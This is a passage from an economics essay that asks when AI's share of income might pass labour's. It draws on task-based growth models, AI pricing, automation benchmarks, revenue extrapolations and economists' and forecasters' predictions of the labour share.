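Splitting unit labour costs into pay and productivity, as Bernstein does, helps explain the recent fall. The percentage change in labour's share is then roughly hourly pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. BLS reports that in the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay grew by 0.7% after inflation and output per hour by 2.4%. Labour's share should therefore have fallen by about 1.7%, or 0.9 of a percentage point, if businesses' own prices rose as fast as consumer prices. The share fell even though workers' hourly pay rose after inflation and they worked 0.2% more hours,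 because output grew faster than their pay.

Much of the difference went to profits. At American corporations outside finance, profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% over the same year, while labour costs per unit fell by 0.8%. Profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter, according to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). Replacing staff with AI could well raise a company's profits, but so could raising its prices. Oil prices rose sharply in the spring and summer of 2026, and a higher oil price lowers a producer's labour share even if its wells and crews stay the same.

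Economists disagree about AI's part in the falling labour share. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union told Scheid that companies are spending heavily on AI and data storage, and that the returns are going largely to shareholders. James Knightley of the bank ING thinks AI has raised productivity and allowed many companies to delay or reduce hiring, though he says workers have been getting less of the rewards of growth for 25 years.

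Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains largely predate the AI boom and come from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and tighter cost control. Daco therefore counts automation among the causes, but not AI. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics similarly credits investment in equipment and research, as well as workers who found better jobs after the pandemic and have stayed long enough to get good at them. Martin doesn't mention AI, although some of the new equipment is presumably AI servers.

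Adoption figures don't settle the argument. Scheid cites figures from the jobs site Glassdoor showing that mentions of AI in employees' reviews of their companies rose by 240% in the year to May 2026, but these measure how much people talk about AI, not how much work it does. American net imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers, reached a rate of $450 billion a year in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Many of those machines had probably done little work by the time labour's share hit its record low.

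A rough calculation suggests that AI has been a minor cause of the fall so far. The drop of 2.6 points of output is worth about $580 billion a year for the businesses in the BLS series, based on 2024 GDP. Customers outside China were spending about $175 billion a year on generative AI in June 2026. For AI to explain the whole fall, American companies would have to save at least three dollars in pay for every dollar that all these customers spend. This is possible, since AI can be far cheaper than the person it replaces. But $580 billion is about 5% of all the pay in those businesses, and hours worked did not fall, so the savings would have to come almost entirely from forgone hiring or raises.

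Liberty Street Economics' *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that the fall since the pandemic mostly resembles earlier ones. In cycles before 2000, the labour share typically rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. The recent path looks similar so far, except that the late rise hasn't come. It didn't come in the two cycles before the pandemic either. The economists also find that the labour share fell within industries, and that the decline wasn't caused by business moving away from labour-heavy ones.

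That second finding fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, but it also fits most rival explanations. Higher mark-ups lower labour's share within an industry, and so does the growth of one retailer at the expense of another. The industry comparison also stops in 2024, so it can't show whether something changed in 2025 or 2026.

### Why the income test needs a second figure

A fall in labour's share shows that other kinds of income have grown faster than pay, but not which kinds. Even if automation caused the whole fall, the gains might have gone to the owners of combine harvesters and welding robots, which don't count as advanced AI. Anyone estimating AI's share of income would still have to find out how much of the gains went to AI.

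A separate figure for AI income is also useful when labour's share isn't falling. If AI replaced accountants over the next ten years while care homes and AI auditing firms hired as many people at the same pay, labour's share might stay near 53%, much as it held steady in America between 1947 and 1987. The separate figure would still show AI's income growing, while a smaller share went to landlords, owners of older machines or other owners of capital.

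## Could machines do most of the work and still earn less than people?

Machines could in principle do most of the work and still earn less than people. Their income depends on the price of their work as well as the amount, and the price could fall so far that they earn less as they do more. By the income test, such an economy would not count as mostly automated, even if machines did nine-tenths of the tasks.

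### How plentiful machines can earn less

The standard account comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Machines do a fraction b of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. All tasks matter equally, and a unit of machine work achieves as much as a unit of human work, but machines can't do the human tasks at all. Write K for the amount of machine work, L for the amount of human work and s for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If machines and people each earn what their last unit of work adds to output, then

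machine income / labour income = (b/(1 − b))^(1/s) × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

When s is below 1, more of one task is a poor replacement for another, just as extra roof tiles don't make up for missing wiring. The second exponent is then negative, so adding machine work lowers the ratio.

Suppose machines do 90% of tasks and s is 0.5. The exponents are 2 and −1, so the ratio is 81 divided by K/L. The table gives output and incomes as multiples of what people would produce without machines.

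| Machine work per unit of human work (K/L) | Output | Machine income | Labour income | Machine income / labour income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 55.2 | 24.7 | 30.5 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 92.5 | 6.9 | 85.6 | 0.081 |

Machines do 90% of tasks in every row, but their income goes from eight times labour's to less than a tenth of it. Total machine income peaks when K/L is 81, where machines and people each earn 25. Beyond that point, adding machines reduces their total income.

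Machines can do most of the work and still earn less than people because the price of machine work falls so far. When K/L is 1,000, each machine task gets 111 times as much work as each human task. Buyers have little use for so much of one part of a product without more of the other parts, so the price of machine work falls to about 1/12,000 of the price of human work. Spending on each machine task is then less than 1% of spending on each human task, so machines earn less in total even though they do nine times as many tasks. In a hospital, for example, AI might read the scans, write the notes and send the bills for almost nothing, and nearly all of a patient's bill would pay for the nurses.

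Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Aghion and colleagues suggest that automation may be why farming's share of GDP is falling towards zero, since automation makes food cheap and people don't buy much more of it.

The fraction b also changes over time, and a higher b raises machine income. Aghion and colleagues describe how the spread of automation raises capital's share of income while the falling price of tasks already automated lowers it. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Capital's share rises from zero to about a third and stays there, while people earn about two-thirds of income for doing a shrinking fraction of the tasks.

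Machines could do most of the work and still earn less than people only if there were a huge amount of machine work. With an elasticity of substitution (s) of 0.5, people who do 10% of the tasks keep two-thirds of income if the ratio of machine work to human work (K/L) is 162. The ratio has to be about 19,600 if people do 1% of the tasks, and about 2 million if they do 0.1%. Aghion and colleagues concede that the outcome depends on assumptions that economists don't know enough to make.

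The result also depends heavily on s. Acemoglu and Restrepo set s to 0.8, and machines then still earn 2.8 times as much as people when K/L is 1,000. People catch up only when K/L reaches about 59,000. If s is 1, machines earn nine times as much as people at any K/L above 9, and if s is above 1, extra machine work raises machines' share of income. So machines could do 90% of the work and still earn less than people, but only if tasks are very hard to replace with one another or machine work is extremely plentiful.

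K includes tractors and looms as well as AI, so AI's own income would be lower still.

### AI prices today

AI is getting cheaper, but so far its income is rising. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that customers send to its newest models and $40 per million tokens that the models write (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The previous versions cost $10 and $50 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). After a 20% price cut, Anthropic needs customers to use 25% more tokens to earn the same revenue.

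Korinek and McKelvey found that the price of a given level of ability falls much faster, because customers who are happy with last year's ability can switch to a cheaper model. Yet spending on running the models more than doubled in 2025. In terms of the formula, AI has moved into new tasks fast enough to outweigh its falling price. If Baumol's effect took over, AI companies' combined sales would shrink even as people used AI more, which has not happened yet.

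### If machines can do every task

Labour income stayed high in the example because machines could never do the last 10% of tasks. The next table shows what happens when machines can do more of the tasks, with K/L still at 1,000 and s at 0.5.

| Tasks machines can do | Machine income / labour income | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.081 | 92.5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.3% |
| 99.9% | 998 | 0.1% |
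| 100% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

(In the last row the formula no longer applies. Machines and people can do all the same tasks, so a unit of either earns the same.)

Labour's share falls from 92.5% to 9.3% when machines become able to do nine-tenths of the remaining human tasks. The incentive to build such machines would also be enormous. In the first row, an hour of human work costs as much as about 12,000 hours of machine work, so a machine would be worth using even if it took 10,000 hours to do a person's one-hour job. Trammell and Korinek (2023) similarly argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if machines that can do all work can be built at any cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable and labour's share will fall towards zero.

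Trammell and Korinek find an exception, in which machines could build more machines without human help but making consumer goods would still require both machines and people, with an elasticity of substitution between them of exactly 1. Labour's share would then stay constant however fast the economy grew. They set this case aside because it depends on that exact value.

#### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task theory with Daron Acemoglu, makes two assumptions in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). First, computers can do all economically valuable work, including physical work through the machines they control, given some finite amount of *compute*, or computing power. Second, the supply of compute grows without limit. Under these assumptions, labour's share of GDP goes to zero and compute's share goes to 100%.

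Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, from *supplementary* work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless it gets more bottleneck work done or pays ever more for it. If only people did certain bottleneck tasks, the amount of that work would stay fixed while compute did more and more of everything else. The economy would gain by moving some compute to those tasks, so it eventually automates all bottleneck work.

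From then on, a worker who does bottleneck work is worth the compute it would take to replace them. Suppose a country has 100 workers and replacing each one would take 10 units of compute, so together they are worth 1,000 units. If the country's data centres also supply 1,000 units, labour gets half of all income. If they supply 99,000, it gets 1%. Each worker still earns the price of 10 units, which settles at a constant level in Restrepo's model, so pay stops growing but doesn't vanish. Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI arrived, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If total wages were lower, a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and carrying on as before.

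The second premise requires a lot of growth in computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. Even at the lower estimate, the brains of the world's 3.6 billion workers would perform 36,000 times as many operations as all its computers. This comparison is very rough, since a job may need far less compute than a brain uses, and computers already do some tasks much more cheaply. But it suggests that Restrepo's result, even if correct for a distant economy, could be a poor guide to the years when people are applying the income test.

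One objection to the first premise is that some work needs a human touch. Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for a machine's shortcomings. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and he doubts that many people would insist on a human. If people would accept the machine once it was good enough, the job takes a large but finite amount of compute, and his result holds. The result fails for any service that people would want only from another person, however good the machine.

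#### Is there a hardest task?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks all the tasks that make up human work by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking. The effect on wages depends on whether the ranking has a top, and the human brain's finite computing capacity suggests that it does. In that case machines eventually reach the top, and wages collapse to what a machine earns for the same work. Output keeps growing, so labour's share shrinks towards zero. But if the ranking has no top, and enough of the work consists of very complex tasks, wages may rise forever.

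Korinek and Suh also consider what happens if society keeps some jobs for people even though machines could do them. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, wages could keep growing. A law that only a person may sentence a criminal would protect judges' pay as effectively as any technical limit on machines would.

Wages can also collapse before machines can do everything. Suppose K/L is 50 and machines can do 90% of tasks. By the formula, machines earn 1.6 times as much as people, so labour gets 38% of income. Then a sudden advance lets machines do 99% of tasks. Using machines for all of those tasks is profitable only if K/L is above b/(1 − b), which is now 99. Since K/L is still 50, some people work at the same tasks as machines and can't charge more than the price of machine work. Labour's share drops to 2% and total pay falls by 93%, even though the economy still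 needs people for 1% of its tasks.

If more machines were built and K/L grew to 10,000, people would again earn slightly more than machines. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages similarly collapse after a burst of automation and recover once enough capital has built up. An economy could therefore pass the income test for some years and then fail it, even though machines did the same fraction of tasks throughout.

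#### Workers who train their replacements

In Aghion and colleagues' model, tasks that are hard to replace with one another protect workers. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds that such tasks can instead hurt workers once AI learns from the work itself. People may leave records when they do a task, and developers can use those records to train AI. If the economy can't do without the tasks that humans do, people keep doing them and generating records until machines can do them too. In the long run, machines do almost everything and wages stagnate.

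If tasks can easily replace one another, the economy may instead concentrate on tasks for which it already has plenty of data and leave the others to people. Wages then keep rising. The outcome depends on s and on how quickly extra data stops being useful.

Farboodi and colleagues expect the last stretch of automation to be slow unless the capital stock also grows. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, if it fell from 20% in year 10 to 10% in year 20, it might not reach 5% until year 40. Machines could therefore do most tasks for a long time while people still earned a good deal from the rest.

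### Would people keep paying for human work?

Labour income might stay high even after machines could do everything, because people like some things better when other people do them. A robot could play the violin perfectly and audiences might still pay to hear a person. Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author, examined this possibility for Forethought in March 2026. In his example, a person's satisfaction is

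10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods a person has, and L is the quantity of things that people make or do for that person. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work can add at most 1 more. The person's taste for human work is mild, since they could live very happily without it.

Suppose L stays at 1 while machines become more productive. Human work gets 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that one more adds only about 0.0005 to their satisfaction, compared with 0.37 for more human work. For example, someone with a warehouse full of luxury cars and clothes would probably prefer a concert ticket to more cars and clothes.

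As in the hospital, spending moves to whatever stays scarce. But in Trammell's example, machines could do the human work perfectly well, so better technology wouldn't remove the workers' advantage.

Trammell doubts that this will keep labour's share high in practice. His example treats everything machines make as a single good that people eventually tire of. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that singers would one day earn nearly all the country's income, because people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and now has less than a fifth, because companies kept introducing new drinks. AI developers also keep releasing new products, so although the price of last year's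 ability collapses, many customers move to a better model that costs nearly as much as the old one did.

Other things besides human work will also stay scarce. Rich people might instead spend their money on natural beaches and historical artefacts, or on lawsuits and wars in which each side tries to outspend the other. Enjoying human work also takes time. Seeing a mediocre play takes an evening even if the ticket is free, and fewer people will want to give up that time as machine-made entertainment gets better.

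Trammell's best evidence is a study of the United States by the economist Joachim Hubmer. Hubmer found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce, and that the price of capital goods has fallen relative to consumer goods. Both should have helped labour's share as the country got richer. The share fell anyway, because companies found new uses for capital fast enough to outweigh both effects. AI is likely to be good at finding new uses for itself, so capital's share could grow faster than it has in the past.

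Some evidence suggests that people will still pay for human work when machines can do it better. People pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, although the computers are much better. Trammell and Korinek add childcare and religious services as work that people may always want from other people. But the arts, entertainment and recreation sector accounts for only 1.1% of American GDP, and its workers' pay accounts for less than 0.6%. Work of this kind would have to grow enormously to keep labour's share near its present level. Trammell concludes that a taste for human work will probably slow the decline in labour's share without stopping it.

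If he is wrong, machines might produce all the world's food, houses and cars while most income went to performers and carers, so the income test would not be met. That result seems right if "most of the economy" means most of what people spend money on, but wrong if it means most of the work.

### High AI income with little automation

The income test can also overstate automation. If a few AI owners have enough market power, they could earn more than all workers combined while people still do most of the tasks.

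Suppose every worker in an economy produces $100,000 a year alone and $250,000 with an AI assistant that costs $5,000 a year to run. The assistant does only a few of the tasks, but it makes workers much better at the rest. If many companies sell such assistants, competition pushes the price down to about $5,000. If employers also compete for workers, each worker earns up to $245,000. At that wage, AI income is about 2% of labour income.

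Now suppose that one company controls the only assistant. It can charge almost $150,000, because employers are better off paying that than doing without it. Workers are left with about $100,000 each, and AI income is 1.5 times labour income. The economy passes the income test at any price above $125,000, even though people and machines do the same tasks as before.

Market power alone wouldn't let an AI company earn more than all workers combined while people still did most of the tasks. If its AI only replaced people, employers wouldn't pay more for it than for the people it replaced. A company whose AI took over a fifth of all human tasks could then collect about a fifth of the old wage bill, well short of what the remaining workers still earned. To earn more than they did, the company would need AI that added far more to output than the replaced workers had.

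A shortage could have the same effect without a monopoly. Korinek and Suh observe that compute might earn very high returns until companies have built enough of it, which could take a long time, and then earn only the same return as other capital. Trammell lists patents, trade secrets and natural monopolies among the things that could keep a product scarce, and these might last longer than a shortage of chips. AI prices are falling rapidly, which suggests that no developer currently has anything like the power of the company in the example.

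Restrepo's economy could also pass the test with little automation of existing jobs. He suggests that much of today's work may be supplementary, possibly including design, customer support and the work of judges, and that people may keep doing it. Compute would go to bottleneck work, such as mastering fusion energy or defending the Earth against asteroids, and would earn nearly all the income. A count of today's jobs would then show little automation, even though machines produced most of the economy's output by doing work that hardly exists today.

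### What share of tasks do machines do now?

A direct measure of b, the fraction of tasks that machines do, would help. Acemoglu and Restrepo could only infer changes in b from industry data. More recently, researchers have tested how much paid work AI can do and counted the tasks people use it for.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, totalling over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The average project is therefore worth a little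 under $600 and takes a professional about 25 hours.

The best system automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic showing that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, roughly double the 20.8% of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is very fast progress, but 41.3% is not an estimate of b. The index covers only work that people can do remotely, so it leaves out nurses, farmers and plumbers. Brand and Burnham (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026) also point out that its projects are well defined and largely self-contained. A freelance designer has to find out what a vague client wants and adapt when the client changes their mind. An AI system could score 100% without being able to do either.

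To approximate an ordinary job, Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The models have to find the relevant background themselves. In October 2026, the best ones scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. These results are hard to turn into a share of tasks, because the share depends on whether partly finished work counts. If it does, AI can arguably do about two-thirds of the job, but an employer who wants to hand the job over completely might say that AI can't do it at all.

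All these tests measure what AI can do, but b depends on what it actually does. Anthropic has used records of how people use Claude to estimate the share of each occupation's tasks that they already bring to it, weighted by the time the tasks take. It calls this *observed exposure*. The Decoder reports that it is 74.5% for computer programmers and 70.1% for customer service representatives, but zero for 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards. Observed exposure is generally well below the share of tasks that language models could do in theory, which is 94% in computing and mathematics and 90% in office work.

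Observed exposure could overstate b, because a programmer who asks Claude for help with a task may still do most of it. It could also understate b, because Claude's records don't include work that people give to other companies' models.

AI's share of income is far smaller than any of these figures. Korinek and McKelvey's $251 billion for the United States is about 0.2% of world GDP and 0.4% of world labour income. The gap exists partly because the tests leave out most of the world's work and companies don't yet use AI for everything it can do. AI work also costs much less than human work. If a model wrote two million tokens to finish an average project from the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic would charge $80 for those tokens, compared with almost $600 for a freelancer. An income equal to 0.4% of the world's pay could mean that AI does 0.4% as much work as people if it is paid at human rates,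 4% as much at a tenth of those rates, or 40% as much at a hundredth.

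## When might AI income overtake labour income?

The date depends on how far AI income is behind labour income and how fast it is catching up. If AI income grows by the same factor every year relative to labour income, then

years to crossing = ln(labour income / AI income) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the yearly factor. If AI income triples while labour income stays the same, g is 3. If labour income also grows by 5%, g is 3/1.05, or about 2.86.

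If labour income is 300 times AI income, AI income would overtake it in 5.2 years if g is 3 and in 14 years if g is 1.5. A fourfold difference between estimates of AI income would change the date by only 1.3 years in the first case and 3.4 years in the second.

The table applies the formula to some of the earlier estimates of AI income, with world labour income at $62 trillion.

| AI income now | Years if g = 3 | g = 2 | g = 1.5 | g = 1.2 |
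|---|---|---|---|---|
| $64 billion (net return, upper limit) | 6.3 | 9.9 | 17.0 | 37.7 |
| $175 billion (generative AI sales outside China) | 5.3 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 32.2 |
| $251 billion (gross return, United States) | 5.0 | 7.9 | 13.6 | 30.2 |
| $1,750 billion (replacement wages at ten times sales) | 3.2 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 19.6 |

The largest estimate of AI income is 27 times the smallest, but using it instead of the smallest only cuts the time until AI income overtakes labour income by about half. Growth matters much more, since that time is six times as long at g = 1.2 as at g = 3.

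As in the toy economy, AI income overtakes labour income sooner if its gains come out of people's pay. If all of them did, the two would be equal at about $31 trillion each. This would bring the crossover forward by about seven months if AI income tripled every year, and by 1.7 years if it grew by 50% a year.

### Extrapolating the AI companies' sales

You and Bye made a similar calculation for Epoch AI. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. They calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the world economy in about six years. They call this "not really a reasonable forecast", but they think it is a good way to see what is at stake, since either growth slows within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy.

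The income test sets a lower bar than the whole world economy, because labour gets only a little over half of GWP. At the same speed, AI sales would pass labour income about seven months before they matched GWP. (Sales overstate AI income, but at this speed that makes little difference to the date.)

The last year of the extrapolation is the hardest to believe. If AI income tripled from about $21 trillion to $62 trillion in that year, the increase of $41 trillion would be more than a third of what the world now produces. World output would have to grow by that much in one year, or workers and other owners of capital would have to lose income to make up the difference.

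Growth already seems to have slowed. You and Bye note that the two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. The combined figure for October and November, $131 billion, is only a quarter higher than August's. If it kept rising by a quarter every three or four months, it would roughly double each year. At that rate, AI income that started at $175 billion would take 8.5 years to pass labour income, about three years longer than if it tripled annually. But a few months of run rates are weak evidence either way, especially when the companies calculate them differently.

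### Will the growth last?

People usually expect a company's growth to slow as it gets bigger. According to You and Bye, this might happen to the AI labs as they run out of easy technical improvements, their products mature, and most people who want AI have it. Their revenue would go from tripling each year to doubling, then growth would fall to 50% and finally to the 20% to 30% of a mature technology company.

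If AI income started at $175 billion and grew for one year at each of the first three rates, measured relative to labour income, it would reach about $1.6 trillion after three years. That would close less than half the gap with labour income on a logarithmic scale. At 25% a year from then on, AI income would take another 16 or 17 years to pass labour income, in the mid-2040s.

The recent boom may also be a one-off. You and Bye suggest that AI coding agents became good enough for serious work around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and that many customers then signed up at once. Something similar happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022 and reached a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023. Growth then slowed, with revenue tripling in 2024.

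The case for continued growth is that AI products keep changing. A company that sells the same product every year eventually runs out of new customers, but an AI lab may find more by releasing a more capable model. According to You and Bye, AI might next become able to handle large projects and office work outside programming. If each advance brings in new customers, total revenue could keep growing fast even as growth from earlier advances slows. Revenue also pays for more computing power, which helps the labs build better models and earn more revenue.

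So the date depends largely on how much of the growth comes from better models rather than from more people using the existing ones. You and Bye think that if the two labs' revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and models then stopped improving, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. But $1 trillion is 1.6% of world labour income, so the spread of existing models would leave AI far short of passing the income test unless the industry grew far beyond that size.

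### What the companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter start from what companies spend on AI instead of what they earn from it. They reason that companies would not buy so many chips and data centres unless they expected to at least recover the cost. A surge in spending therefore shows how much more productive the companies think AI has become.

The five biggest spenders invested $155 billion in 2022. If that just offset a 25% annual loss in the value of their equipment, the equipment was worth $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, including $1,090 billion in 2027. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure from contracts and company statements because none of the five had published a forecast for that year.

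In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of m, the companies first have to replace a quarter of the old stock and expand it to m times its size. In each of the next three years, they have to replace a quarter of the larger stock. In billions of dollars, the total cost is

620 × (1.75m − 0.75)

This equals $2,452 billion when m is about 2.7, so the companies are spending as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive.

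Wachter and Wachter call this a boom, and suppose that another boom of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Extra GDP from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% |

The spending figures support only the first boom. The 50% chance of another boom is an assumption, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. So the range from 8% to 39% shows what would follow from zero, one or two more booms, and the investment data aren't evidence for any one of the three over the others.

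These percentages are also shares of output, not of income paid to AI. In the model, capital earns a third of each sector's output. The other two-thirds goes to labour, which Wachter and Wachter include in their productivity measure rather than show separately. Even with two more booms, AI capital would therefore earn only a third of 38.7%, or about 13% of the economy's income. Labour would always earn two-thirds of all income in this model, so AI could never pass the income test, however many booms occurred.

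An estimator could object that AI does most of the AI sector's work and should get credit for all of the sector's output. AI would then earn 38.7% in the highest scenario. With two-thirds of the rest, labour would earn 40.9% and still be slightly ahead. But with 52.6% of the rest, its present share of world GDP, labour would earn only 32% and AI would be ahead. The same output forecast can therefore put either one ahead, depending on how the estimator divides the income.

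Wachter and Wachter's AI sector is also far bigger than in the earlier estimates. They put its output before the boom at about $870 billion a year, partly because they count all five companies' capital spending. That is about eight times what customers outside China spent on generative AI in the year to June 2026. The model holds the rest of the economy at its old size, which makes AI's share a little too large.

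The method measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the build-out with the fibre-optic cables of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more than customers turned out to need. Companies may also overspend because they are in a race that only one of them can win. To check this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. Across the five companies, the implied rise in productivity still ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. A race alone therefore doesn't explain the spending, though shared over-optimism still could. Wachter and Wachter also consider the opposite error, that cautious managers or would-be monopolists are investing too little.

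For the years after 2030, they use stock prices to estimate a 4% yearly chance of another boom. By 2050, the AI sector's expected share of output is about 20% starting from the moderate scenario and 57% starting from the singularity scenario. A third of those shares would be about 7% and 19%.

### What forecasters expect of labour's share

A forecast of labour's share can rule out a crossing without any estimate of AI income. If labour income is more than half of GWP, AI income must be smaller.

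Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, expect labour to keep just over half of GWP until 2030. *What will the global labor share of gross domestic product be* (RyanBeck, 2024) collected forecasts from 21 people over three weeks in late October and November 2024, and their combined estimate was 50.7%. A second version of the question with the same title (Metaculus, 2024) has 25 forecasters and an estimate of 52%. The ILO's figure for 2025 was 52.6%. Both groups are small, and the first made its forecasts before the AI labs' revenue rose sharply.

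The American forecasts are more recent. In early December 2026, Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gave these figures for labour's share of US national income.

| Year | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37 | 57.8% | 53.4% to 60.7% |
| 2035 | 50 | 55.7% | 51.0% to 60.3% |

National income excludes depreciation, so these shares are higher than the equivalent shares of GDP. With depreciation at its 2019 level, 55.7% of national income would be about 47% of GDP. AI could then earn more than workers only if land, buildings and all other capital earned 6% of GDP or less. The Metaculus question *What will the labor share of national income (%) be* lists an ageing population as a reason to expect a higher labour share, because scarce workers can ask for more pay, and narrowing access to the best AI models as a reason to expect a lower one.

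The most detailed forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

Participants forecast how they expected the American economy to develop, and how it would develop under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

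| Economists' median forecast of labour's share | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| All things considered | 54.3% | 50% |
| If AI progress is slow | 55% | 52% |
| If moderate | 54% | 50% |
| If rapid | 52% | 45% |

AI experts expected the labour share to fall further, to 40% by 2050 if progress is rapid. For AI income to exceed labour income then, it would have to be more than 40% of output, leaving less than 20% for everything else. With the economists' forecast of 45%, less than 10% would be left. By the survey's measure, non-labour income is now about 45% of output, and almost none of that goes to AI. So the typical economist in the survey probably doesn't expect AI income to pass labour income in the United States by 2050, even if machines can do most work by 2030.

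The economists' reasons mostly concern how long it takes to put a technology to use. Many mentioned electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Even under rapid progress, they expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that some expected shortages of energy and chips to hold AI back, since power plants and data centres take years to build.

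Karger and colleagues find that the experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether such AI will arrive. If this is right, figures for what companies pay for AI and how many people they still employ would do more to settle the argument over the crossing date than news of a better model.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this survey. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, although Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and location. The forecasts for 2030 may also already be out of date. The survey's starting point of 55.5% for 2025 is close to the BLS figure for early that year, so it probably uses the same or a similar series. By the third quarter of 2026, the BLS figure was 52.7%, already lower than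 the economists expected for 2030 and less than a percentage point above their forecast for rapid progress. Part of that fall could reverse.

The forecasts of labour's share in 2030 could be right even if AI income grows as fast as the revenue extrapolation assumes. If AI income started at $175 billion in June 2026 and tripled every year, it would be about $14 trillion in mid-2030, when people could still be earning half of GWP, and it would pass labour income in late 2031. The forecasts for 2050 conflict with the extrapolation, because the economists expect American GDP to grow by only 3.5% a year around then, even after rapid AI progress. AI income couldn't keep tripling once it was a large part of an economy growing that slowly.

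### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Before the current AI boom, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of statistical warning signs that computing and AI were about to push economic growth past a point after which it would keep accelerating. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that such a change should show up in advance in ordinary economic data, and concluded that it was not near.

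*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the results. If a singularity were approaching, productivity and wage growth should have been speeding up, but both were slowing down. Capital should have been getting much cheaper and more plentiful, but outside computing its price was falling slowly, and the stock was shrinking relative to output. Only two signs pointed towards a singularity. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and computers and software were a growing share of the capital stock. At those rates, each share would take about a century or more to approach 100% or become dominant.

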